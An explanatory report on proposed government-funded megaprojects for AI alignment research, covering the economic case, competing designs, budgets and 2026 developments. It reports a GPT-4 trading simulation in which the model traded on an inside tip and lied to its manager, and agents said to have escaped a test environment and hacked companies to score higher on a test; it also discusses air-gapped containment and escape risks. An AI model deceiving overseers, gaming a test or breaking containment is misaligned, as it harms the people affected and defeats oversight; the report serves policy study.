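# Government megaprojects for AI alignment and safety research

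## What is a government megaproject for AI alignment?

A government megaproject for AI alignment is a proposed public research program, with a central organization and a budget in the billions, to learn how to make artificial intelligence safe. It would produce methods, tests and explanations for whoever builds powerful AI systems. Advocates usually compare its scale and organization to those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva run by a group of mostly European governments.

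### What the research is about

A modern AI system is built around a model, a program that learns its behavior from large amounts of data instead of following rules that a programmer writes. Developers therefore cannot tell from the code what the system will do. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes an experiment in which alignment failed. Researchers gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the role of a stock trader in a simulation and told it to make money and obey the law. The model made a profitable trade on an inside tip. When its simulated manager asked why it had made the trade, it gave a false explanation.

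Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained model in order to explain and predict its behavior. In 2024 a team at the AI company Anthropic found patterns inside a medium-sized language model that corresponded to concepts such as unsafe code and deception. Strengthening or weakening a pattern changed what the model wrote. The team claimed only that the approach might plausibly become useful for safety. Alignment and interpretability are both part of safety research, which covers all research meant to reduce harm from AI, including model testing.

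Capabilities research instead aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. One recent example is letting a model use extra computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. This technique has led to particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations.

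Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that make it up. Whoever holds the weights can run, alter and inspect the model. For instance, researchers have altered the weights that carried knowledge useful for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The model then scored close to chance on questions about those subjects but did almost as well as before on others. An outsider who can only type questions into a company's chatbot cannot do this.

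Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, which in practice means data centers full of specialized chips. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. Developing such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, compute and talent, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Independent scientists cannot afford to repeat work at these prices, which is one reason people who want more safety research look to governments.

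### How it differs from building, testing and regulating AI

The Manhattan Project is also used as a slogan for a nearly opposite plan. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence, or AGI. AGI is a hypothetical system that would match or surpass people at almost all mental work. The commission's program would aim to build such a system. An alignment program might also train large models in order to study them, but it could succeed without ever producing a more capable one. Calls for a "CERN for AI" often left open whether the goal was safety or capabilities, as Darryl Wright found in a 2023 course project. The two kinds of program can be told apart by what would count as success.

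A testing agency measures what a company's existing model can do, such as whether it would help someone design a biological weapon. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's AI testing center do this work. Their findings apply to particular models and start to become outdated when the next model is released. A research program would look for methods, including better tests, that carry over from one model to the next.

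Finally, a regulator writes rules and penalizes those who break them, so it needs legal powers more than laboratories. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe separate institutions for these functions. An "Advanced AI Governance Organization" would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" would acquire or develop advanced systems and spread access to them, and an "AI Safety Project" would conduct technical research. They accept that one institution could take on several of these roles, and existing bodies already do. UK AISI, for example, tests models and also funds alignment research at universities.

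### The economic case for public money

The case rests on the idea of a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) defines this as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. A stable climate is the usual example. Much safety knowledge has both properties once it is published. If a laboratory publishes a reliable way to detect when a model is lying, rivals can use the method without using it up, and anyone who reads the paper can copy it.

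Suppose the lie-detection method costs $100 million to develop and would be worth $30 million to each of ten developers, or $300 million in total. A developer that paid for the research alone would lose $70 million, so each does best by waiting for another to pay. Blomquist and colleagues expect this free-riding to keep investment in AI safety below the level that would be best for society.

The example still understates the gap, because it counts only developers. Bengio and colleagues point out that many harms from AI fall on people who are neither its makers nor its customers, such as the victims of fabricated intimate images. No company's accounts include what those people would gain from safer models. Competition also discourages safety work, since a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one.

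A company could keep its method secret instead. Economists would then call the method a club good, like a journal that only subscribers can read. Secrecy gives the company something to sell, which restores its incentive to do the research. But rivals' models would go without the method and the public would stay exposed to those models, so much of the research's benefit would be lost.

Exploratory research needs money up front, before anyone knows whether it will work, and it produces ideas and algorithms, which leak to competitors more easily than machinery does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the market therefore probably supplies too little exploratory safety research, and that public grants are essential. Governments have long funded basic science for the same reason.

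All this is mostly inference from theory. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that nobody had directly studied safety investment in the AI market, although economic principles and evidence from other industries gave cause for concern. Tsoy (2026) has since modeled the incentives mathematically in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In the model, a provider trains a language model, decides how much to spend on its safety, and then bargains over access fees with several firms that build competing products on it. Accidents cost those firms money, so a safer model is worth more to them, but bargaining lets the provider recover only part of that added value through higher fees. The provider may therefore spend less on safety than would maximize either the industry's profits or the combined welfare of firms and consumers. The firms themselves generally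 spend more than would maximize the industry's profits.

Tsoy's result is useful because it does not depend on free copying. In the model, customers pay for safety, and the provider can still fall short on safety. The result is theoretical, though, and covers everyday failures such as toxic language and unqualified advice. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

States can free-ride on one another just as companies can. To explain why one government might still pay for something that benefits the whole world, Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's notion of a "privileged group", an actor large enough, and with enough at stake, to gain from providing a public good even if nobody else contributes. A state that hosts leading AI companies, or that has a great deal to lose from an accident, might qualify.

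### What companies have reason to do anyway

Developers can reply that a good deal of safety research pays for itself, because nobody wants to buy a model that ignores instructions or insults customers. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots far more helpful, and companies adopted it widely.

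Publication records partly support the reply. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 1,527 papers on generative AI from companies and 3,578 from universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The company papers received 119,845 citations and the university papers 78,858, and the companies' lead in citations was even larger in research on safety and reliability. Citations show whose work other researchers use, but not whether enough work is being done or whether it covers the right problems.

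On coverage, Delaney and colleagues offer the most specific evidence. They sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and asked of each area whether it would help a company's reputation, ease its dealings with regulators or make its products more useful. Better use of human feedback accounted for 39 percent of the papers and interpretability for 24 percent. Three areas had few papers or none, and gave companies little reason to do more:

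- **Safety by design** looks for kinds of AI that come with strong theoretical grounds for trust, such as a mathematical proof that the risk stays below a set level. The count found two papers. The work is speculative and slow, and the first systems to come out of it may be less capable than ordinary ones.
- **Multi-agent safety** deals with accidents that arise when several AI systems interact. No paper in the count belonged mainly here, although Google DeepMind had published related work that the search missed. When systems from different companies fail together, it may be unclear whom to blame, so no company has a strong reason to prevent the failure.
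- **Model organisms of misalignment** are simple models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, to see whether safety techniques remove it. One paper qualified. A company that documents such dangers may invite new regulation, and if an accident follows, a court may find it negligent for having known.

The counts stop in 2024, so they are out of date, and they leave out unpublished work. The incentives have probably changed less. Even within the well-covered areas, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favor techniques that were nearly ready for use over those that needed years of study. They also saw a reason for outsiders to develop safety tests, however many the companies produce, because a company benefits from a test that its own model can easily pass.

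The reply narrows the economic case but does not defeat it. Companies will fund research that improves the next product. Research whose benefits come late, or that mainly protects people who buy nothing from the company, needs another source of money, though not necessarily a megaproject. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that compulsory insurance might provide some of the money, if AI developers had to buy cover from a jointly owned insurer that also paid for safety research. The public-good argument shows that the market underfunds safety research, but not by how much or how a government should organize the spending.

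### Three ways to organize the work

People often describe such programs with historical labels. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, the AI Futures Project complains that people jump from a Manhattan Project to an Apollo Project to a CERN, treating the names as plans. For alignment research, the labels reduce to three designs, which differ mainly in who chooses the research questions.

A crash program puts one director in charge and accepts waste and duplication to get a result sooner. The Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves, built plants for several methods of making bomb material at once because nobody could be sure which would work. Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), invokes the project for its speed and decisiveness. This design is good for reaching a clearly stated goal fast because the director can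 move people and money from a failing approach to a promising one without negotiating.

A shared facility owns expensive equipment and opens it to visiting scientists, who use it to study their own questions. The precedents are CERN and ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe would offer compute, engineers and access to advanced models, and might attract researchers who would not otherwise work on safety. Such a facility gives many independent teams instruments that none of them could afford alone. But CERN owns its accelerators, while a safety facility might depend on companies to lend it their most valuable models, and visitors could copy the weights. Ho and colleagues also worry that the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that develop frontier models, and they suggest dual appointments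 as a partial remedy.

In a large grant fund, applicants propose research questions and reviewers choose among them. A small working example is the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, which is supported by British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, as well as charities and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and it can also provide cloud computing and advice from the institute's researchers. A grant fund can try many ideas from many disciplines at once, which is useful when nobody knows which are right. It is poorly suited to assembling a large engineering team. The Alignment Project's largest grant is less than one percent of the cost of developing a frontier model. A government could also combine the designs by having a facility run the machines and a fund pay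 outside teams to use them.

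## Who has proposed one, and what would they build?

Several people proposed an alignment megaproject in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Later plans are longer and more international, and they add aims besides alignment, including European competitiveness and building superhuman AI.

### A national crash program

Samuel Hammond's essay of May 2023 for the Foundation for American Innovation stays closest to the wartime model. Hammond gives the project five functions:

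1. It would bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on common safety rules.
2. It would build government data centers under the highest security.
3. It would compel the companies to collaborate on alignment, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities.
4. It would let university researchers and other outside scientists study the inside of large models.
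5. It would train models for the government's own use, which would protect sensitive data and give the state a counterweight to corporate power.

Hammond thought the companies would have to join a public-private venture run by officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency, because he did not think invitations to the White House would be enough. The venture would first sort AI research into three tiers, much as biologists sort laboratories by the danger of what they handle.

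Green research uses or extends existing large models, and companies could continue it as before. This category would include nearly all commercial products. Orange research includes models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4. A company doing it would have to disclose its plans confidentially, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep its model weights private. Red research covers the largest training runs, which companies could do only in secure government data centers under official oversight. They would also work there on a shared plan for building and testing the most powerful models yet.

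A training run's compute could roughly indicate its tier. Hammond expected to lower the limits as training became more efficient. Companies passed GPT-4 long ago, so officials would now have to move the orange line. The disclosure rules would bind every AI company under US jurisdiction, including those outside the venture.

The secure data centers would have an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks, so that a model could not escape onto the internet. Hammond wanted the government to use them to train models far more powerful than companies could yet afford to build. Computing gets cheaper, so companies will be able to sell such models in a few years. By training them early, the government would learn what they can do and how they fail before anyone has a commercial reason to release them. Hammond put the cost at several billion dollars. For comparison, he put the upper estimate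 for training GPT-4 at $200 million and the cost of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money.

Researchers would deliberately train some of these models to behave badly, which Hammond considered too risky for a private company. They would also test the "hard takeoff" hypothesis, the idea that an AI system could improve itself to superhuman ability too quickly for people to intervene. Hammond admitted that the experiment might produce such a system. He answered that if alignment is as hard as the pessimists believe, the disaster would come anyway or the project would supply real evidence for shutting AI development down. His answer depends on the containment holding, because if it failed, the government would have caused the accident years before the market could have.

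A larger and less secret part of the program would employ people to do interpretability research, which Hammond described as labor-intensive work that few outsiders had the access or computing power to attempt. As an example, he cited OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 artificial neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. Only about 1,000 of the explanations accounted for at least 80 percent of the neuron's behavior. Hammond also noted that companies were not spending hundreds of millions of dollars on models that perform worse but are easier to understand. Funding could come through competitions, government research programs or temporary organizations set up to solve one problem. Existing alignment groups would help choose the priorities and might run the project.

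### Grants, prizes and networks

A sociologist at the University of Chicago, writing in Salon in the same month, asked governments to fund an international "San Francisco Project" more ambitious than the Manhattan Project. The proposal followed an open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The sociologist found the pause appealing but politically impossible, because AI promised such large profits and software is hard to regulate, and argued that governments could still speed up safety research even if they couldn't slow the development of capabilities.

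The essay offered three ways to organize the project without choosing one. The first was a single air-gapped facility for researchers and their computers. The second was major grants to start and support safety laboratories at many universities, connected by shared infrastructure. The third was a system of cash prizes, perhaps including a billion dollars for a complete solution to the alignment problem.

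A prize costs the government nothing until someone succeeds, and officials do not have to guess which approach will work. But the judges would need a test to distinguish a real solution from one that only looks convincing, and researchers do not agree on such a test. Entrants would also have to pay for computing before they won anything, so the prize would suit companies better than the university laboratories in the second form.

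Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, suggested a more restrictive design in the *Financial Times* in April 2023, which is mainly a way to contain development. Work on the most powerful systems would move to an "Island", a sealed and highly secure site, and a system could leave only after its builders had shown it to be safe. In the same year, Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, proposed spreading the research across a network of publicly funded laboratories.

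By the time Donald Trump returned to office, advocates were adapting the idea to a government more interested in beating China. *How Trump can make AI safe*, an opinion article in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, called for a "Manhattan Project-style initiative" that would fund many neglected and unconventional approaches to alignment at once. In August 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed an approach far from ordinary computer science. Its plan, *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, would chart the connections in the mammalian brain in order to solve problems in neuroscience, psychology and AI robustness.

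The wartime vocabulary also appears in requests that have little to do with alignment. Byrd (2024), in *A+AI*, asked the government to fund a "crash project" on the threats from algorithms of every kind, including disinformation, fraud and surveillance.

### An international laboratory for safety alone

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe comes closest to a program devoted solely to alignment. They expected governments and companies already worried about AI risk to start it, and named the United States and Britain as likely founders. Membership would widen later so that developers worldwide would accept and use the results. Unlike CERN, the project would not have to belong to governments, because much of the expertise is in companies and civil society. It would publish its safety findings. Members could collectively own commercially valuable inventions or get cheap licenses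 to them, which would give countries a reason to join.

The project would borrow advanced models from companies, and Ho and colleagues suggest ways to make a company less afraid of losing its secrets. Researchers who design tests of a model's behavior can often work through an API, an online connection that carries questions and answers while the weights stay with the company. Researchers who trace the computations inside a model need the weights, but an older model that is less valuable to a thief may be enough for their work. The project could also limit its membership, divide sensitive information among separate teams and review results internally before releasing them.

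Ho and colleagues are unsure that the project would be the best way to make technical progress, because companies might refuse it access to their models and safety researchers may understand models better when they work alongside the people who build them. They suggest that their Frontier AI Collaborative, which would have its own advanced models, could become a leading safety project if it received more money. This would solve the access problem, but the safety researchers would then work for an organization that also had to develop and distribute models.

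*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes a "CERN for AI Safety" that would try to help people better understand and control AI systems. Because it would not depend on sales, it would have different incentives from a company, and its presence might lead companies to compete on more than raw capability. The paper lists it as one of four projects that people might mean by a "CERN for AI." Of the other three, one would supply computing power to any large research project, another would train frontier models for the benefit of all, and the last would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medicine.

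They also explain how rivals could cooperate. CERN, the International Space Station and ITER all involved countries that distrusted one another, and ITER's members include the United States, China and Russia. Each country could raise its contribution a little after the others had raised theirs, and hold money back if it became worried about safety. As contributions grew, each member would be less likely to also be paying for a secret project of the same size. This works better for a joint project to build frontier models than for a safety laboratory, because a country could contribute to a laboratory that cost a few billion dollars and still have plenty left for a competing model.

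Sastry and colleagues are cautious about all these proposals. They warn that a CERN for AI could be one of the most radical expansions of the power of international organizations in history, and that in the worst case an oppressive government could take control of the technology. There is no agreement on how to govern such a body. These dangers come mostly from putting AI development in one place. A laboratory that studied other people's models would have much less power to abuse, but unlike the members of a joint development project, it could not halt a dangerous training run.

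### Plans that would also build advanced AI

Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, accepts more of that concentration in exchange for time. Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, imagines a civilian coalition of companies and countries that would start small and work in four steps:

1. Members design chips and data centers from which nobody can steal a model. Brundage notes that today's large AI data centers are insecure and the secure ones are small. An intelligence agency might attack the new ones regularly to test them.
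2. Members pool their safety research. Companies test one another's models, AI systems do much of the research under human supervision, and outside scientists study the most advanced models on site or through special connections. The members also agree on rules for going further, including how large a risk of catastrophe the public is willing to accept.
3. Members combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build AI far beyond human ability.
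4. The coalition spreads the benefits around the world, partly by distributing smaller and weaker versions of the resulting systems.

Brundage argues that competition discourages companies from pausing over safety problems and scatters the best security and safety engineers among rivals. In his view, a single project with a long lead could draw on all of these experts and slow down when it needed to.

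The order of the steps weakens this argument. Brundage does not propose stopping companies from advancing during the first two steps, and the members pool their computing power for capabilities only in the third. The coalition would therefore do most of its safety work before it had the lead that is supposed to give it time. The project resembles an alignment program through the second step, but the third changes its purpose. Computing power that had gone to automated alignment research, done largely by AI systems, could then move to automated capabilities research, which Brundage expects to speed up AI progress.

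Brundage calls the sketch a starting point and admits to several gaps, including that he had not decided whether to exclude military work. To keep power from concentrating wherever the machines are, he suggests requiring wider consent for more serious decisions and leaving some of them to randomly chosen people, who would have no company or government to favor.

The most detailed design is *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. It builds on a call for a "CERN for AI" by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The institution would cost an estimated €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centers. The European Union and member countries would provide most of the money, and companies would contribute some in return for benefits such as secure computing.

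Its legal basis would be Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to create "joint undertakings" for research. The think tank asked The Good Lobby for an independent legal comparison, and The Good Lobby recommended this form after examining six existing institutions. A joint undertaking can take public and private money, set its own salaries, develop commercial products and admit countries outside the EU. It can also start quickly. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing venture, began work ten months after it was proposed. But EuroHPC has struggled to hire staff. EU auditors reported that it recruited only 21 more people in 2023, for a total of 36. The Centre for Future Generations traces EuroHPC's administrative problems to unclear governance, and wants the new body's rules to state which hiring decisions belong to the board and which to the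 executive director. It also warns against copying the restrictive hiring conditions that EuroHPC set for itself.

Representatives of the member countries would sit on the governing board and decide strategy, and the institution's leaders would manage daily operations. Two independent expert boards would advise the representatives. One would check that the work still served the mission, and the other would advise on building and releasing larger models. Companies could give advice but not vote.

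The founders would be countries from the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join as full members, with votes and access to sensitive models, or as partial members limited to less sensitive work. Members could suspend or expel a country that passed on technology without permission.

Research would follow the example of ARPA, the American defense agency whose projects included the forerunner of the internet. A program director would spend three months defending an idea before experts, then have wide freedom to pursue it for five to seven years, mostly by funding teams elsewhere. Sensitive research would stay with permanent teams in secure buildings. The institution would release its early models openly. As models became more dangerous, it would license the weights to approved companies. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous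 models and sell only access to them.

Alignment is a secondary aim of this plan. The Centre for Future Generations would guarantee at least 25 percent of spending on computing and staff to foundational research, which includes interpretability and AI designs with mathematical guarantees. The rest could go to large models, new chips and applications such as managing power grids. Some of the large models would test ways of making AI trustworthy, so the safety share could be higher than a quarter. The Centre included the guarantee because it expects that money would otherwise shift toward work with quick results. It also wants the institution to help European industry from the start, and to be one that could eventually advance the capabilities of the world's best AI systems.

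### After the agent incidents of July 2026

OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its AI agents had broken out of a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The incident supports Hammond's demand for physical disconnection, because the agents escaped from an ordinary test environment. It also makes training even more dangerous models early, as he wants to do, look riskier than it did in 2023.

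A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

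The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. Mowshowitz stresses that this is a request to prepare for later coordination. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes that the signatories do not call for a stop or a pause. The request specifies no sum or institution and does not mention alignment research. Tools for slowing AI development would give alignment researchers more time but would not fund their research.

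The Institute for Progress answered within days with 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) agree that the government should prepare, but they call "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies and warn that nobody yet knows how much automated research will accelerate AI. Their recommendations, as Clark (2026) summarizes them in *Import AI 468*, include more transparency about automated research, technology for verifying what AI developers are doing, and investment in society's ability to withstand harm from AI. One purpose is to let governments speed up research that makes further automation safer. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes separate measures with no central laboratory.

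The US government is already paying for a large AI research program, but its aim is to speed up American science. Riddle (2026) reported in August, in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, that the $5 billion Genesis Mission had funded nearly 300 research efforts in fields from biotechnology to nuclear energy. The program suggests that Washington will pay for AI research on this scale when it expects faster science in return.

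### Where the proposals contradict one another

The proposals differ most on whether to build models. Hammond wants the state to train systems more advanced than any on the market, while the San Francisco Project was supposed to avoid capabilities work. Ho and colleagues take a middle position, in which the project would borrow models from companies. A government could not follow all three, and the choice would determine most of the budget.

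Advocates also disagree about whether it is good for alignment research to make AI more capable. The Las Vegas Review-Journal article claims that the best alignment research does this by making AI more reliable, and presents it as a way for America to stay ahead. The sociologist in Salon feared that a safety project could become "yet another force" behind dangerous AI.

The proposals also differ on who takes part and whether they have a choice. Hammond would compel American companies to join and would build a national system before an international one. Brundage hopes companies will join voluntarily, partly to avoid harsher regulation or nationalization, and says a global project cannot ignore China. The European plan leaves both the United States and China out of its founding group, although most of the leading AI companies are in those two countries. Sastry and colleagues see cooperation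 between rivals as one of the main attractions. If several governments built their own versions, they would compete for the same small group of safety researchers, which is the waste Brundage wants to end.

Only one of the plans in the table gives a total budget, and its sponsors would spend most of the money on data centers.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Members | Product | Budget | Own models? | Openness |
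|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project for AI Safety (Hammond) | US government | US AI companies, by compulsion | Safety rules, alignment research, early knowledge of powerful models | Several billion dollars for training; no total | Yes, larger than companies can afford | Top secret for red research; test facilities for outside scientists |
| San Francisco Project (Salon) | Governments | International | Technical methods for building safe AI | No total; perhaps a $1 billion prize | Not specified; warns against capabilities work | Not specified |
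| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Governments, companies and civil society | A few risk-conscious founders, then many countries | Methods for making AI reliable and harder to misuse | None given | No, borrows from companies | Publishes safety findings; restricts access to models |
| CERN for AI Safety (Sastry and colleagues) | Participating governments | International, possibly including rivals | Better understanding and control of AI systems | None given | Not specified | Not specified |
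| CERN for AI (Brundage) | Companies and governments together | A small coalition that grows | Secure data centers and safety methods, then superhuman AI | Members pool resources | Yes, from the third step | Open about decisions and incidents; protects weights and some algorithms |
| CERN for AI (Centre for Future Generations) | EU, member countries and companies | EU and EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Trustworthy general-purpose AI, applications and hardware | €30–35 billion over three years | Yes | Open by default; tighter control of dangerous models |

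## How large would it be, compared with what is spent now?

Few advocates of an alignment megaproject have drawn up a budget. Those who suggest a size usually base it on a historical project, ask for a fixed share of AI research spending, or estimate how much it would be worth to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Their proposals range from a few billion dollars in total to several trillion a year.

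### Borrowing a figure from history

In his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond argues that the United States could easily afford something similar to the Manhattan Project, which cost $24 billion in today's money. He calls that sum "pocket change" and says the country lost six times as much to unemployment insurance fraud during the Covid-19 pandemic. The only amount he proposes is several billion dollars for training runs. He gives no figure for the data centers or for the researchers who would study the models.

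According to an article in Lawfare, the Manhattan and Apollo programs each cost about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. "Another Manhattan Project" could therefore mean $24 billion in total, adjusted for inflation, or $100 billion a year, scaled to GDP. The figures differ so much because the American economy has grown much faster than prices.

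A government can't work out what alignment research needs from either figure. The wartime money went largely into factories for bomb material, whereas an alignment program would buy chips and researchers' time. The Centre for Future Generations based its estimate on such items and arrived at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, or about €10 billion to €12 billion a year. If the whole budget went to computing and staff, the quarter that the plan guarantees to foundational research would be €2.5 billion to €2.9 billion a year.

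### A third of AI research spending

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety (*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, 2023; final version published in *Science*, May 2024). The advantage of a share over a fixed sum is that safety research would grow with the industry.

It is hard to decide what to take a third of. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). A third of that would be about $240 billion. But the $725 billion is capital spending on things like data centers, many of which will serve paying customers, so it is a poor substitute for a research budget.

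A government can apply the one-third rule directly only to its own spending. A third of the $5 billion Genesis Mission, the American program to speed up science with AI, would be about $1.7 billion. To reach a third across the industry, officials would have to tax companies or order them to spend more. An order would give companies a reason to relabel product development as safety research, which would be easy for techniques that serve both purposes, such as human feedback.

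### What a lower risk would be worth

The most developed economic estimate comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. It starts from the value of a statistical life, a figure of about $10 million that US agencies use when they write safety rules. Agencies use it to value small reductions in risk, not to price any particular person's life. Removing a 1 percent chance of death for one person is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000.

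GDP per person in the United States is about $85,000. By this reasoning, Americans should be willing to give up more than a year's income to avoid a 1 percent risk that AI kills everyone. If the catastrophe would come within 10 to 20 years, they could pay 5 to 10 percent of their income each year instead. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the money removes the whole risk. Jones compares this spending with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost almost 4 percent of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

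Jones then builds a model in which money removes only part of the risk. A typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction, which strikes once, if at all, at the end of a ten-year period. After spending *x*, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could remove at most, and α measures how effective the money is. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The person should keep spending until another dollar would do only as much good as a dollar of ordinary consumption.

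In his baseline, Jones sets the risk at 1 percent and assumes that money could remove at most half of it, and that spending an entire year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. He counts only the welfare of people alive today and assumes that companies will develop advanced AI. The optimal amount is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

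The result depends heavily on the assumptions about effectiveness:

| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a tenth of the removable risk | 0 |
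| Money can remove at most a tenth of the risk | 0 |

In the model, the best amount to spend drops abruptly to zero as research becomes less effective. It is more than $2 trillion a year if spending a year's GDP on research would remove a fifth of the removable risk, but zero if it would remove a tenth, because even the first dollar would then do more good as consumption. Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of alignment research removes, so a government could not tell which case it was in.

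Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values for the uncertain quantities. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the runs and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of them. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. The best amount was above zero but below 1 percent in fewer than 2 percent of the runs, so the model almost always yields either no program or one far larger than advocates have proposed.

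The baseline result is also hard to reconcile with the simple calculation. Ten years of spending at 15.8 percent of GDP would cost about $134,000 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The equations in the March 2025 version appear to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of a single year, which would make the recommended shares of GDP much too high.

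The value of a statistical life is more useful for working out what a program of a given size would have to achieve. The United States has about 340 million people, so a $24 billion program would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of everyone there dying by about 1 in 140,000. If the risk is 1 percent, the program would need to remove less than a thousandth of it. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, $24 billion would achieve a little over a third of that reduction. But he defined effectiveness in terms of a whole year's GDP, and each of the first few billion dollars spent in a small field might do far more good than the average dollar of a trillion. The money might also do no good if the researchers pursued the wrong ideas.

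This case does not require an unusual moral theory. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, without the longtermist argument that the welfare of far-future generations should guide policy. They write that democratic governments cannot use that argument because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

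### What governments spend now

Most of the money that governments announce for AI safety goes to testing. The research plans of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT 2025) gave UK AISI £66 million for the 2025–26 financial year and £60 million for each of the next four years. The four-year total of £240 million is about 0.4 percent of the department's research budget for those years. DSIT said this would be enough to maintain the institute's current operations. Over the same period, it planned to raise the yearly budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research in many fields, from £184 million to £400 million.

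The plans give the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) a single budget line, which doesn't separate its testing of companies' models from its alignment research. This cash budget also leaves out the institute's priority access to a public computing program worth more than £1.5 billion.

In October 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents during testing, the government promised the institute another £120 million, twice its planned annual budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives the sum as $161 million. If the government spreads the money over the three full financial years left in the plan, the institute will have about £100 million a year.

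Little of the new money is clearly for alignment. Paul reports in *UK to build £300m AI 'biosecurity lab' to defend against future pandemics* that the Treasury said the money would help the institute develop standards to guard against AI's risks. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* says it is for testing and research. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that the same Budget included £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue and £140 million to help British AI companies grow.

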